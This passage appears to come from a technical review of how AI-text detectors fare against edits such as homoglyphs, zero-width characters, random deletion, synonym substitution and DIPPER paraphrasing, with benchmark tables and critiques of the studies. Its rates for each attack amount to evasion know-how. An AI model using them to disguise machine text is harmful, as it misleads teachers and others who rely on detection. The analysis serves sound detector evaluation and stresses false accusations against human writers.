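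Adding zero-width characters also makes the text much longer in tokens. Li and colleagues scored at most 512 tokens of each text, which truncated 5.2% of the unaltered texts and 99.4% of those with zero-width characters. The detector then judges much less of the passage. Deletion could raise or lower the token count, because it removes characters but breaks the remaining words into more tokens.

*RAID* has no random deletion, so the table can't include it. A trigram survives deletion with probability (1 − p)³, which is 86% at p = 0.05 and 12.5% at p = 0.5. These figures, and the estimate that deletion at p = 0.05 hits 23% of tokens, suggest that deletion does more damage than the case and spacing edits in *RAID*. The comparison is rough because it depends on how heavily *RAID* applies its own edits, and because an edit rate can count a token that splits into three pieces as more than one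 change.

### Scripts that build one letter from several codes

The arithmetic so far has treated each character as a letter. Computers store text as a series of numeric codes, and in English each letter has one code. In Hindi, Telugu and Tamil, a visible letter often combines a consonant with a vowel sign, and each part has its own code. A visible letter together with its marks is called a grapheme cluster.

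The Hindi word नदी (nadī, "river") has two visible letters, न and दी, but three codes, which are the consonants न and द and the vowel sign for a long "i". A program that deletes codes at random may remove the द and leave the vowel sign behind. The sign then attaches to the consonant before it and produces नी (nī), a letter that was not in the original word. If the vowel sign is left at the start of a word, it has no consonant to attach to, and software often draws it on a dotted circle. Ordinary writing mistakes don't look like that, and a detector might react to the malformed letter when the tester wanted to measure its reaction to a missing one.

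Deleting whole visible letters avoids this and keeps the amount of damage comparable between languages. नदी has two visible letters but three codes. At p = 0.05, it stays intact with probability 0.95², or 90%, if the program deletes visible letters, and 0.95³, or 86%, if it deletes codes. At p = 0.5, the figures are 25% and 12.5%. Deleting codes could therefore make a detector appear weaker in Hindi than in English simply because the program damaged more of the Hindi words.

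Standardising the codes beforehand doesn't solve the problem. Devalla and colleagues convert their texts to a standard form, NFC, which merges a letter and its accent into one code where such a code exists. "é" becomes a single code this way, but दी remains two. They write in the main text that deletion respects grapheme clusters, but the formula in their appendix refers only to "characters". Anyone who repeats the test needs to decide which unit the program deletes, because the same p gives a different attack in each case.

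### When deletion stops being a fair test

Robustness tests usually rest on the assumption that the altered text still serves its purpose. An unreadable essay won't get a good mark, even if no detector flags it. The examples below show a 71-character sentence with characters deleted by hand, in about the number expected at each deletion rate.

| p | Deletions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | The committee will publish its report on the flood defences next month. |
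| 0.05 | 4 | The comittee will publsh its reporton the flood defences next mont. |
| 0.20 | 14 | The commttee will pulis its rport on te fodefnces net mth |
| 0.50 | 36 | h cmtewl pbsit eoton efod dfceex mo |

At p = 0.05 the sentence looks careless but is easy to read. At 0.20 a patient reader can probably recover most of it, although the reference to the flood is mostly lost. At 0.50 the meaning is gone. Devalla and colleagues, who use that rate, call its effect on readability minimal and liken the damage to natural typing errors. That description is very hard to accept if their program deletes half the characters, as the formula specifies.

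The value of p at which a text becomes unreadable varies. Readers use context to repair damaged words, so a familiar subject tolerates more deletion than an unfamiliar one, and a name that appears only once may be impossible to recover. Some deletions also produce another real word, so the reader may not notice that anything is missing. "Next" becomes "net" in the example above, and "there" can become "here".

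Numbers lose their meaning at lower deletion rates than words do, because a reader can rarely work out a missing digit from the ones that remain. At p = 0.05, a four-digit year loses at least one digit 19% of the time, and a history essay with ten such years has only about a 13% chance of keeping them all intact. The essay would still be readable, but some of its facts would be wrong or missing. A tester who wants to preserve meaning strictly would have to exempt digits or use a much lower rate.

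Automatic measures can't show where the limit is. Levenshtein distance weights every deleted character equally, so deleting the word "not" is three edits, the same as deleting one letter from each of three long words that remain clear. Semantic similarity scores are more relevant, but they usually come from a language model that has to tokenize the damaged text first, so a low score may reflect the model's trouble with misspellings rather than a reader's.

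The more direct check is to give altered texts to people who haven't seen the originals and ask them to restore the sentences or answer questions about the content. The readers should be fluent in the language and script being tested, because a result for English at p = 0.05 may not hold for Tamil.

Random deletion makes a text implausible as a real submission before it makes it unreadable. A 2,000-character text with 100 characters missing is legible, but a teacher would notice the errors long before consulting a detector. Deletion rates of 0.01 or below, or at most 20 missing characters in this text, are closer to what a hurried typist might hand in. Heavier deletion can still be useful for studying which features of a text a detector depends on, provided the tester doesn't present the result as the detector's likely failure rate on real submissions.

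## How do detectors react to edits that need no dictionary?

Most edits that break up tokens make a text less predictable to a language model, as the missing letter in "government" did. Typos therefore tend to make machine-written text look more human to a likelihood-based detector. A few edits have the opposite effect, and trained classifiers' scores can shift in either direction.

### Why damaged text usually looks human

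Suppose machine texts average −2.0 on mean log-likelihood and human texts average −2.5. If a few typos lower the machine average by 0.5, the two averages are equal and the detector can do little better than guess. More typos push the machine average below the human one, so the detector ranks most pairs of machine and human texts in the wrong order and AUROC falls below 0.5.

An AUROC near 0 means that the scores separate human and machine texts almost perfectly but in reverse, unlike an AUROC of 0.5, which is chance level. The reversal happens because the edits make the machine texts the least predictable in the collection.

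Wang and colleagues plotted this reversal for DetectGPT and for their version of GLTR, which averages next-token probabilities. As they added edits to the machine texts, the human and machine curves first overlapped and then switched places. DetectGPT regained some accuracy when they made it ignore the least probable tokens in each text, which suggests that a few very improbable tokens caused much of the loss.

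Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars are harder to predict because both compare the text with a model's predictions at the same positions, and damaging the text changes those predictions as well as the tokens. In an invented example, a token has a probability of 0.05 in both an intact sentence and a badly damaged one. In the intact sentence, the model gives one other candidate 0.9 and another the remaining 0.05, so the average log-probability of the alternatives is about −0.4. The token's own log-probability is −3.0, which is 2.6 below that average and counts towards a human verdict. In the damaged sentence, the model spreads the other 0.95 evenly over 950 candidates, and the average drops to −6.7. The same token is now 3.7 above average and counts towards a machine verdict.

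### Why some edits do the reverse

An edit can make a text more predictable by adding a regular pattern. In RAID's version of zero-width insertion, invisible characters alternate with visible ones throughout the text. Once the pattern has repeated a few times, a language model can assign the next invisible character a probability close to 1, so its log-probability is close to 0.

Suppose an intact five-letter word is a single token with a log-probability of −3.0. Inserting an invisible character after each letter forces the tokenizer to split the word into ten tokens, one for each letter and each invisible character. If the five letters have a combined log-probability of −6.0 and the invisible characters add almost nothing, the word as a whole becomes less probable, but its mean log-likelihood per token rises from −3.0 to about −0.6.

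This explanation fits what Shill and Nandi found for mean log-likelihood, though they don't offer it themselves. It also applies to text written by people. A human essay full of invisible characters could easily look more predictable than ordinary machine text. The effect varies between models because some pick up the pattern better than others.

### Why trained classifiers fail differently

A trained classifier learns from examples rather than applying a fixed rule about predictability. If none of its training examples contained doubled spaces or Cyrillic letters inside English words, nothing in the training determines how it should label such text. It may label all of it human-written or all of it machine-written, regardless of the author.

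A classifier can also learn features that have little to do with token damage. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) tested a single RoBERTa detector on English text and found that it labelled 76% of human academic texts as machine-written. The paper's explanation is that the detector treated formality as a sign of machine generation. Homoglyphs got past the same detector in 41% of cases, and next-token probabilities would not have predicted either figure.

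Dugan and colleagues found that one classifier's detection rate rose after some model-based attacks. They suggest the attacks accidentally made the texts more like the classifier's training data.

### Typos in *Stumbling Blocks*

The 2024 benchmark by Wang and colleagues contains the most direct test of random typos, including deletions. GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, continued the openings of human news articles. The likelihood-based detectors also used GPT-J to score the texts, an advantage detectors rarely have in practice. Wang and colleagues added typos to the machine texts, at most one per word, and left the human texts unchanged. They took letter frequencies into account rather than choosing characters purely at random, but they used no word list.

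Changing two to six characters per text pushed most of the detectors below chance. According to Wang and colleagues, that is 0.35% to 1.06% of the characters, which implies texts of about 570 characters.

They also compared four kinds of typo at a higher edit distance of 17 to 18 per text, or about 3% of the characters. They report each result as a percentage of the detector's AUROC on unaltered text. The table converts those percentages back into AUROC.

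| Detector | Unaltered | Insertion | Deletion | Substitution | Transposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLTR | 0.84 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Log-rank | 0.87 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| DetectGPT (10 rewritten copies, normalised) | 0.85 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| OpenAI classifier, small | 0.83 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| OpenAI classifier, large | 0.89 | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
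| RoBERTa trained on ChatGPT answers | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| DeBERTa trained on GPT-J news | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.90 |

The likelihood-based detectors in the first three rows almost completely reversed the ranking. Deletion harmed them slightly less than the other edits did, but the difference hardly matters in practice when a detector has fallen from 0.87 to 0.09. Transposition may be stronger than it looks. If Wang and colleagues counted each swap as two edits, as Levenshtein distance normally does, then about nine words with swapped letters harmed these three detectors more than about eighteen words with a missing letter.

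The edits affected the classifiers differently. OpenAI's two, trained on GPT-2 output, fell well below chance. The DeBERTa classifier, which Wang and colleagues trained on text from the same generator and subject area as the test text, barely changed. They suspect OpenAI's classifiers failed because their training data was out of date. That may be part of the reason, but the RoBERTa classifier did better with typos than without them, even though it was trained on ChatGPT's answers to questions, which are not much like GPT-J's news articles either.

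Small differences in the DeBERTa row may be unreliable. DeBERTa's AUROC was 8% higher on text with a mixture of all four kinds of typo than on unaltered text, although each kind alone lowered it by about 3%. The effect of a mixture should normally fall between the effects of the individual kinds.

The RoBERTa classifier improved from 0.88 to 0.98, which means that typos made machine texts score as more machine-like. This is troubling because, if the classifier treats typos themselves as a sign of a machine, it might also flag people who type carelessly. Wang and colleagues altered only machine texts, so their experiment can't rule this out.

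### Altering the human texts as well

A one-sided test alters only the machine texts, so a detector can score well by responding to the alteration rather than to authorship. For example, a program that only counts invisible characters would have an AUROC of 1.0 if the tester inserted them only into the machine texts. If the tester inserted them into every text at the same rate, its AUROC would be about 0.5.

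To study this problem, Shill and Nandi took 720 machine texts and 1,440 human texts from RAID, spread evenly over eight kinds of writing, such as news, recipes and poetry. The machine texts came from eleven generators. Each text had eleven altered versions, one for each of RAID's attacks.

The study's nine detectors are configurations of seven methods. Mean log-likelihood, log-rank and Lastde all use GPT-Neo, an open model with 2.7 billion parameters. Lastde is a newer method that treats a text's token probabilities as a time series. Fast-DetectGPT appears three times, once each with GPT-Neo, GPT-2 XL and the smallest GPT-2. The other three detectors are Binoculars, RADAR and a RoBERTa classifier trained on ChatGPT's answers.

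For each detector, Shill and Nandi used the threshold set on half of the unaltered human texts, at 1% false positives, and never refitted it to altered text. With the threshold fixed, they measured what share of the altered machine texts the detector caught and what share of the altered human texts it wrongly flagged. They also calculated two versions of AUROC:

one-sided = AUROC(unaltered human texts, altered machine texts)

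two-sided = AUROC(altered human texts, altered machine texts)

Binoculars, for example, flagged 6 of the 720 unaltered human texts held back for checking, and 531 of the 720 unaltered machine texts. After Shill and Nandi inserted zero-width characters, it flagged 886 of the 1,440 human texts at the same threshold.

To judge whether a change could be due to chance, they resampled the texts 1,000 times and refitted the threshold to unaltered text each time. They called a change significant if its 95% confidence interval excluded zero.

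They repeated the study on DetectRL, a benchmark with four kinds of writing and four other generators, again using 1,440 human and 720 machine texts. DetectRL already included altered human texts, but its designers compared them with unaltered machine texts, which is also one-sided. The designers also refitted the threshold for every condition, so their results could not show a rise in false positives at a fixed threshold.

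### Extra spaces, changed case and random digits

For each detector on RAID, the table shows the percentage of machine texts it caught before the slash and the percentage of human texts it wrongly flagged after it. Both groups of texts were altered in the same way. Fast-DetectGPT uses GPT-Neo here.

| Edit | Binoculars | Fast-DetectGPT | Lastde | Log-likelihood | RADAR | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
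| None | 74 / 1 | 69 / 1 | 41 / 1 | 21 / 1 | 24 / 1 | 23 / 1 |
| Extra spaces | 62 / 0 | 49 / 0 | 37 / 1 | 14 / 0 | 13 / 1 | 0 / 0 |
| Changed case | 67 / 0 | 52 / 0 | 16 / 0 | 16 / 0 | 19 / 1 | 11 / 0 |
| Random digits | 71 / 1 | 61 / 1 | 31 / 0 | 16 / 0 | 23 / 1 | 22 / 1 |
| Paragraph breaks | 72 / 1 | 67 / 1 | 36 / 1 | 19 / 1 | 21 / 2 | 1 / 0 |
| Homoglyphs | 16 / 0 | 8 / 1 | 69 / 71 | 11 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
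| Zero-width characters | 80 / 62 | 6 / 2 | 22 / 10 | 95 / 98 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

RAID applies the edits in these rows at different rates. It changes the case of only 5% of tokens and alters half of the digits, but it replaces every letter for which it has a lookalike.

Extra spaces, changed case, random digits and paragraph breaks all reduced detection, by amounts ranging from trivial to total. None of them raised the false-positive rate above 2% for any of the nine detectors. These edits mostly move scores towards "human", so a human text that was already below the threshold stays there. People who write with untidy spacing or odd capitals are therefore unlikely to be flagged as AI because of it, at least at the rates RAID uses.

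An edit that damages fewer tokens can lower detection more. RAID's case edit changes fewer tokens than its spacing edit, but it cut Lastde's detection rate from 41% to 16%, while the spacing edit cut it only to 37%. The random-digit edit leaves about half of the texts unchanged, so Fast-DetectGPT's overall loss of 8 points probably means a loss of about 15 points on the texts that did change.

RoBERTa's results are the most extreme. Extra spaces lowered its detection rate from 23% to zero, and paragraph breaks lowered it to 1%, although neither edit changes any words. Its one-sided AUROC, with extra spaces only in the AI texts, was 0.07. When the human texts had extra spaces too, AUROC was 0.64, not far below the 0.72 for unaltered text. The spaces shifted the scores of all the texts towards "human", but the classifier could still rank the texts moderately well when all of them had extra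 spaces.

A one-sided test can therefore overstate a loss as well as a gain. For mean log-likelihood, changing case lowered AUROC from 0.75 to 0.66 in the one-sided test but left it at 0.75 in the two-sided test. The one-sided figure is more relevant if only people hiding machine text add capitals, and the two-sided figure is more relevant if software alters every text. A school probably receives both machine text edited to avoid detection and text altered by ordinary software.

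Wang and colleagues apparently tested the same RoBERTa classifier as Shill and Nandi, since both papers cite a RoBERTa model trained on HC3, a collection of ChatGPT answers. In Wang and colleagues' study, it was one of two classifiers that withstood every character-level edit, including lookalike letters and zero-width characters. In Shill and Nandi's study, those two edits reduced its detection rate to zero. Wang and colleagues made at most one edit per word in short news texts, while RAID's edits replace or insert characters throughout much more varied writing. Either difference could explain the contradiction, but neither paper tests which one does.

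Shill and Nandi's study didn't include commercial detectors, but Dugan and colleagues tested some in January 2024. They used a false-positive rate of 5% and altered only the machine texts. Extra spaces made almost no difference to GPTZero (66.5% detected before, 66.2% after) or Originality.ai (85.0% before, 84.9% after). With homoglyphs, GPTZero still detected 66.2%, but Originality.ai fell to 9.3%. The companies may have changed how their detectors handle such characters since then.

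RAID doesn't include random letter deletion, the edit that Devalla and colleagues define, so its results can't show how detectors would respond to it. The closest evidence in Shill and Nandi's study is a character-level attack from DetectRL, whose edits they don't describe. That attack reduced Binoculars' detection rate from 73% to 25% and mean log-likelihood's from 42% to zero, and no detector flagged more than 1% of the altered human texts. Mean log-likelihood's AUROC was 0.91 on unaltered text, 0.32 in the one-sided test and 0.88 in the two-sided test. Likelihood-based detectors might well respond to random deletion in the same way, missing many machine texts and falsely flagging few human ones, but confirming this would require a test that alters both human and machine texts.

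### Homoglyphs and zero-width characters

The last two rows of the table show false accusations after edits that a reader usually can't see. In the one-sided test, zero-width characters raise the AUROC of mean log-likelihood from 0.752 to 0.996, which makes the detector look nearly perfect, but in the two-sided test its AUROC is 0.576. At the fixed threshold, it flagged 95% of the altered machine texts and 98% of the altered human texts (95% confidence interval 87% to 100%), so a flag was no longer evidence of who or what wrote the text.

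Shill and Nandi also measured how far the scores moved, taking the distance between the human and machine averages on unaltered text as one unit. Zero-width insertion moved scores towards "machine" by 2.3 units for human texts and 1.4 units for machine texts. If the human average starts at 0 and the machine average at 1, they end at 2.3 and 2.4. Both are far above any threshold that separated the two groups before the edit, and the gap between them has shrunk from 1 unit to 0.1.

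Homoglyphs had a similar effect on Lastde. Its detection rate rose from 41% to 69%, which would look like an improvement in a test that used only AI texts, but it also flagged 71% of the human texts.

Under zero-width insertion, RADAR flagged no texts, machine or human. Yet its one-sided AUROC rose from 0.87 to 0.96, because it scored the altered machine texts higher than nearly all unaltered human texts but below the detection threshold, which only the top 1% of those human texts exceed. It gave the altered human texts similar scores, so the two-sided AUROC was 0.57.

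Across both collections, Shill and Nandi tested 162 combinations of detector and attack. One-sided AUROC was higher than on unaltered text in 39 of them, and 31 of those gains were significant. None remained significant when they altered the human texts too. A few two-sided AUROCs were slightly higher than on unaltered text (log-rank's rose from 0.77 to 0.79 under random digits, for instance), but those differences were small enough to be chance.

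Detectors also falsely flagged human texts as AI-written on DetectRL, though their error rates ranked differently than on RAID. After zero-width characters were inserted, mean log-likelihood and log-rank flagged all 1,440 human texts. Lastde flagged 68%, up from 10% on RAID, and Binoculars flagged 31%, down from 62%. The risk of false accusations seems well established, but the rate for a particular detector on a new collection is hard to predict. Shill and Nandi also cite *Luminol-AIDetect* (2026), in which La Cava and Tagarelli independently found that Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT fail under homoglyph and zero-width attacks.

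These rates come from a very heavy dose of invisible characters. A person who copies a paragraph from a web page may pick up a few, but is unlikely to pick up one beside every letter. Shill and Nandi did not test lighter doses on human text, so the 98% is evidence that the detector can mistake human text for AI text, but not a good estimate of how often it flags real writers. Still, a test on AI text alone would not have revealed this failure. *NormDetect* (2026), a paper on keeping false positives low, argues that a detector in real use must limit them on every kind of human text. That would include human text with stray formatting characters.

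### One detector, four underlying models

Fast-DetectGPT is a formula that can use different language models. Shill and Nandi ran it with the three models already described and, in a separate experiment, with the two Falcon-7B models that its developers' software uses by default. The next table shows its AUROC on RAID and the share of altered human texts it flagged at the 1% threshold.

| Underlying model | AUROC, unaltered | Homoglyphs: one-sided / two-sided | Human texts flagged | Zero-width: one-sided / two-sided | Human texts flagged |
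|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.72 | 0.96 / 0.45 | 70% | 0.48 / 0.58 | 0% |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.76 | 0.81 / 0.52 | 13% | 0.44 / 0.58 | 0% |
| GPT-Neo | 0.83 | 0.52 / 0.60 | 1% | 0.69 / 0.64 | 2% |
| Falcon-7B pair | 0.85 | 0.84 / 0.64 | 23% | 1.00 / 0.58 | 99.9% |

Homoglyphs raise the one-sided AUROC by 0.23 with GPT-2 and lower it by 0.30 with GPT-Neo. The two models use the same tokenizer and so receive the same broken tokens, which means the opposite effects must come from the probabilities each model assigns to those tokens. With zero-width characters, the one-sided AUROC is close to chance for both GPT-2 models and perfect for the Falcon pair.

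Shill and Nandi's conclusion that "a stronger detector is a worse accuser" fits the zero-width results they draw it from, but not their homoglyph results. The Falcon pair, which is better than GPT-Neo on unaltered text in both collections, flags almost every human text with zero-width characters, while GPT-Neo flags 2%. With homoglyphs, GPT-2, the weakest of the four models, flags 70% of human texts, while the much stronger GPT-Neo flags 1%.

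A detector's reaction to these edits depends on its formula as well as its underlying model. Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT have the same AUROC on unaltered RAID texts, 0.854, when both use a pair of Falcon-7B models. With zero-width characters inserted, Binoculars flags 62% of the human texts and Fast-DetectGPT flags 99.9%. With homoglyphs, Binoculars flags almost none and Fast-DetectGPT flags 23%. A published result for "Fast-DetectGPT" under one of these edits is of little use unless the paper names the underlying model, because changing the model can reverse the effect.

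## What do dictionary-based and model-based attacks show that random edits do not?

Deleting random letters spoils words the writer chose and leaves fragments that are rare in a language model's training text. If a detector then misses more machine texts, a tester can't tell which change was responsible. Replacing "publish" with "release" also undoes the writer's choice, but it leaves an ordinary, correctly spelt word. If detection drops after that kind of swap, the likely cause is word choice rather than broken tokens. A paraphrase changes sentence structure as well. To make either change, a program needs a dictionary or a model.

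### Replacing words from a list

In a dictionary-based attack, a program looks up every word of the text in a prepared list. Depending on the mutation rate, it replaces some or all of the words it finds there with the listed alternatives. The list supplies knowledge of which words and spellings exist and which can replace one another.

*RAID*, by Dugan and colleagues, includes two such attacks. One changes every word listed in an American-to-British dictionary. The other misspells a fifth of the words that appear in Wikipedia's list of common misspellings, choosing those to which GPT-2 small assigns the highest probability.

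A synonym list doesn't show which synonyms fit a given sentence. If it gives "curiosity" as a synonym for "interest", the program may change a bank's "interest rate" to "curiosity rate". Wang and colleagues mention this limit in their own dictionary attack, which takes synonyms from WordNet, a database of English words grouped by meaning. A likelihood-based detector may react to such nonsense as much as to the loss of the original word.

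The table gives Shill and Nandi's results on *RAID* for these attacks and three more. As before, each cell shows the percentage of machine texts caught, then the percentage of human texts wrongly flagged. Fast-DetectGPT again uses GPT-Neo.

| Edit | Binoculars | Fast-DetectGPT | Lastde | Log-likelihood | RADAR | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74 / 1 | 69 / 1 | 41 / 1 | 21 / 1 | 24 / 1 | 23 / 1 |
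| British spellings | 72 / 1 | 67 / 1 | 36 / 2 | 20 / 1 | 23 / 1 | 21 / 1 |
| Listed misspellings | 72 / 0 | 65 / 0 | 34 / 1 | 19 / 1 | 22 / 1 | 21 / 1 |
| Deleted articles | 67 / 0 | 57 / 0 | 27 / 1 | 17 / 1 | 19 / 1 | 16 / 0 |
| Synonyms from BERT | 30 / 0 | 22 / 0 | 9 / 0 | 9 / 0 | 16 / 1 | 17 / 1 |
| Paraphrase by DIPPER | 68 / 14 | 59 / 20 | 18 / 1 | 6 / 0 | 21 / 3 | 19 / 7 |

Replacing words with misspellings from a list cut Binoculars' detection rate only from 74% to 72%. This is weak evidence of robustness, because the attack changed only about 1% of the words, and 22% of the texts contained no words it could change. The British-spelling attack changed 0.7% of the words and left 34% of the texts unchanged.

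Per word changed, misspellings may do as much harm as synonyms. Binoculars lost 2 points when misspellings changed 1% of the words and 44 points when the synonym attack changed 21%, which is about 2 points for each 1% in both cases. Fast-DetectGPT with GPT-2 XL lost 5 points to misspellings and 35 to synonyms, so for that detector a misspelling was perhaps three times as harmful as a synonym. These estimates are crude, because rounding alone could move a 2-point loss by a point and the damage may not grow evenly with the number of changes.

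At a 5% false-positive rate, Dugan and colleagues found similarly small losses for most detectors. The exception was OpenAI's large RoBERTa classifier, trained on GPT-2 output, which fell from 56.7% to 39.5%. GLTR uses the same small GPT-2 as the attack but lost only 2.8 points, compared with 1.6 for Binoculars, so the shared model seems to have made little difference.

### Are misspellings from real writing a fairer test?

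A random typo program will produce errors that nobody makes. Le, Lee and colleagues make the fullest case against such programs in *Perturbations in the Wild* (2022), for which they collected altered spellings from people's writing instead of inventing rules for them.

The ANTHRO attack draws on a collection of over 600,000 spelling variants, taken from more than 18 million sentences that include tweets, Wikipedia comments, search queries and comments on news sites. To build the collection, a program gave each word a code based on its first letters and the sound of its remaining consonants, so that "republican" and "republikan" ended up in the same group. Within a group, it treated two spellings as variants of each other if they differed by no more than a set number of single-character edits (one, in the main experiments).

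To compare how realistic several attacks are, Le and colleagues used them to alter offensive words, then searched for the altered spellings in real comments. On Reddit, they counted a spelling only if at least 50 different people had used it, and they found 82% of ANTHRO's spellings and 52% of TextBugger's. In 34 million news comments, they found 56% and 7%. For DeepWordBug, they found none of its 31 spellings on Reddit and 0.3% of its spellings in the news comments.

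People also compared pairs of altered sentences, one by ANTHRO and one by TextBugger. On a scale where 0.5 means no preference and higher scores favour ANTHRO, crowd workers gave 0.82 for keeping the meaning and 0.71 for looking human. Professional annotators gave 0.75 and 0.70. TextBugger's edits sometimes produced a different word, such as "garage" for "garbage", or a misspelling that people don't make when mistyping or spelling by ear, such as "faioure" for "failure".

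This is good evidence about comment sections, but it may not carry over to essays. The search for matching spellings used offensive words, which people often misspell on purpose to get past moderation. Spellings collected from online comments will also tend to match other online comments. The attacked classifiers mostly detected toxic comments, hate speech and bullying, not machine-written text.

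The other objection is that a list goes out of date, covers one language and may be hard to obtain, while a random typo program has none of these problems. Le and colleagues acknowledge that their sound codes were designed for English and might not work for other languages. They also observe that anyone can create a new variant by repeating a letter, as in "diiirty", so a fixed list is never complete. To limit misuse, they kept the full collection private and offered access case by case, which means another laboratory can't simply rerun the test.

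Real misspellings are probably better for estimating how a detector treats careless writers in a particular place and time. Random typos are better for comparing detectors across languages or over several years. A tester who uses a list of misspellings should report how many words it changed.

### Synonyms that fit the sentence

Dugan and colleagues first tried an existing synonym attack for *RAID*, but found on reading the results that the substitutes were poor and easy to spot. They wrote their own, which works in four steps:

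1. The program hides one token and asks BERT to fill the gap, showing it up to 20 tokens on either side. It keeps BERT's 20 likeliest suggestions.
2. It discards suggestions that are a different part of speech from the original.
3. It compares the remaining suggestions with the original using FastText, which represents each word as a list of numbers so that words used in similar ways have similar lists. It discards any suggestion with a similarity below 0.5, where 1 is a perfect match.
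4. When it has done this for every token, it ranks all the surviving swaps by BERT's probability and selects the likeliest, up to half the number of tokens in the text.

In the sentence "The committee will publish its report on the flood defences next month", BERT might suggest "release", "present" and "delay" as replacements for "publish". All three are verbs, and the FastText check would probably keep "release" and might drop "delay". Unlike a dictionary, BERT chooses words that fit the surrounding sentence, but it doesn't check whether the sentence stays true. For "month" it could well suggest "week", a noun that people use in much the same way, and the altered sentence would be grammatical but give the wrong date.

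With the setting at one half, Shill and Nandi found that a median of only 21% of the words changed. A likely reason is that the ranked list can contain several suggestions for the same gap, and many tokens have no acceptable substitute.

That was enough to cut Binoculars' detection rate from 74% to 30% and Fast-DetectGPT's by about two-thirds. Shill and Nandi's explanation is that machine text consists largely of high-probability words. A substitute is usually less probable than the word it replaces, so the score drops. The score drops less for human text because it already contains more unlikely words.

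Shill and Nandi's measurements of the score shifts support this, although not quite as strongly as they claim. On a scale where unedited human texts average 0 and unedited machine texts average 1, synonym substitution moved Binoculars' machine average to 0.26 and its human average to −0.30, so the machine texts moved about two and a half times as far as the human ones. For mean log-likelihood, the averages moved to 0.07 and −0.77, so the machine texts moved only 1.2 times as far. Shill and Nandi write that machine text moves "more than twice as far", but among the likelihood-based detectors this is true only of Binoculars and Lastde.

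The difference shows up in the one-sided and two-sided AUROC figures.

| Detector | Unaltered | Synonyms: one-sided / two-sided | DIPPER: one-sided / two-sided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 0.85 | 0.67 / 0.80 | 0.93 / 0.81 |
| Fast-DetectGPT (GPT-Neo) | 0.83 | 0.58 / 0.77 | 0.91 / 0.73 |
| Lastde | 0.84 | 0.55 / 0.75 | 0.81 / 0.73 |
| Log-likelihood | 0.75 | 0.51 / 0.73 | 0.69 / 0.67 |
| RADAR | 0.87 | 0.87 / 0.85 | 0.86 / 0.79 |
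| RoBERTa | 0.72 | 0.70 / 0.71 | 0.81 / 0.65 |

Mean log-likelihood performs at chance when only the machine texts have words replaced with synonyms, but almost as well as on unaltered text when the human texts do too. In the second case it can still rank the texts, but their scores have all dropped, so the old threshold is far too high. None of the likelihood-based detectors flagged more than 0.3% of the human texts with synonym replacements, so this attack makes detectors miss machine texts but causes practically no false accusations.

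The trained classifiers' AUROC barely changed, falling by 0.008 for RADAR and 0.028 for RoBERTa. Shill and Nandi suggest that classifiers rely on word choice and style, and that synonyms preserve both. The claim about word choice is hard to accept, since using a synonym means choosing a different word. It seems more likely that these classifiers rely on cues the attack doesn't change, such as sentence structure or layout. Adding extra spaces between words reduced RoBERTa's detection rate to zero, but the rate was still 17% after a fifth of the words had been changed.

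The classifiers also detect less AI text at a fixed threshold. RADAR's detection rate fell from 24% to 16%, and RoBERTa's from 23% to 17%. On DetectRL, which has its own word-level attack, RoBERTa's rate fell from 17% to 2%.

Some classifiers do better on texts whose words have been replaced with synonyms. In tests by Dugan and colleagues, the accuracy of OpenAI's RoBERTa classifier rose from 56.7% to 79.4% and that of Originality.ai from 85.0% to 96.5%, while that of Binoculars fell from 79.6% to 43.5%. They suggest that such attacks make texts resemble a classifier's training data. This is plausible for the RoBERTa classifier, which was trained to detect GPT-2's output, because BERT, which supplied the synonyms, dates from about the same time as GPT-2 and learned from similar data. The explanation doesn't obviously apply to Originality.ai, whose training data isn't public.

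Shill and Nandi recommend more study of word substitution because "the main benchmarks omit it". This is wrong as written, since their own synonym results come from *RAID*'s synonym attack, and *Stumbling Blocks* includes two versions of such an attack. They also say that word substitution weakens Binoculars more than any other attack. On *RAID*, that is true for AUROC, but homoglyphs reduce the detection rate further, to 16%.

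### Rewriting whole passages

Kalpesh Krishna and colleagues introduced DIPPER, a paraphrasing model with 11 billion parameters, in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense* (2023). They reported that its paraphrases easily evaded the detectors of the time while keeping the meaning of the original text. Researchers have used it as a standard stress test for detectors since then.

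For *RAID*, Dugan and colleagues used DIPPER to rewrite each text three sentences at a time. The model takes the surrounding text into account, and its settings control how much the wording and order should change. *RAID* sets wording to 60 out of 100 and order to 0. DIPPER can reorder, merge and split sentences, as Wang and colleagues point out, so *RAID* doesn't test everything it can do.

DIPPER can restructure a sentence as well as replace words, which BERT can't do. It can turn "The committee will publish its report next month" into "The report is due out from the committee in a month's time", which no series of single-word swaps would produce. Shill and Nandi found that 96% of word positions differed after DIPPER's paraphrasing. They compared the texts position by position, so one extra word near the start shifts all the later words, and these can count as changed even if they are the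 same words. By the same measure, deleting half the articles changes 82% of positions.

After all this rewriting, AUROC rose for five of the nine detectors: Binoculars, all three versions of Fast-DetectGPT, and RoBERTa. Yet the detection rate fell for all nine. An invented example shows how both can happen. Five human texts score 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, five machine texts score 0.5, 2.5, 7, 8 and 9, and the detector flags any text that scores above 5.5. It catches three machine texts, and its AUROC is 0.68. Paraphrasing then moves the machine scores closer together, to 4.5, 4.6, 5.2, 6 and 7. AUROC rises to 0.92 because the two lowest-scoring machine texts now score higher than four of the five human texts. But the third machine text has fallen below the threshold, so the detector catches only two.

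Something like this appears to happen on *RAID*. Shill and Nandi found that paraphrasing made the machine scores more uniform, and they conclude that DIPPER replaces the generator's signature on a text with its own. *RAID* includes output from older models that Binoculars gives lower machine scores than human writing. DIPPER is also a language model, so it could easily make that output more typical of a machine, while making the most predictable chatbot text slightly less so.

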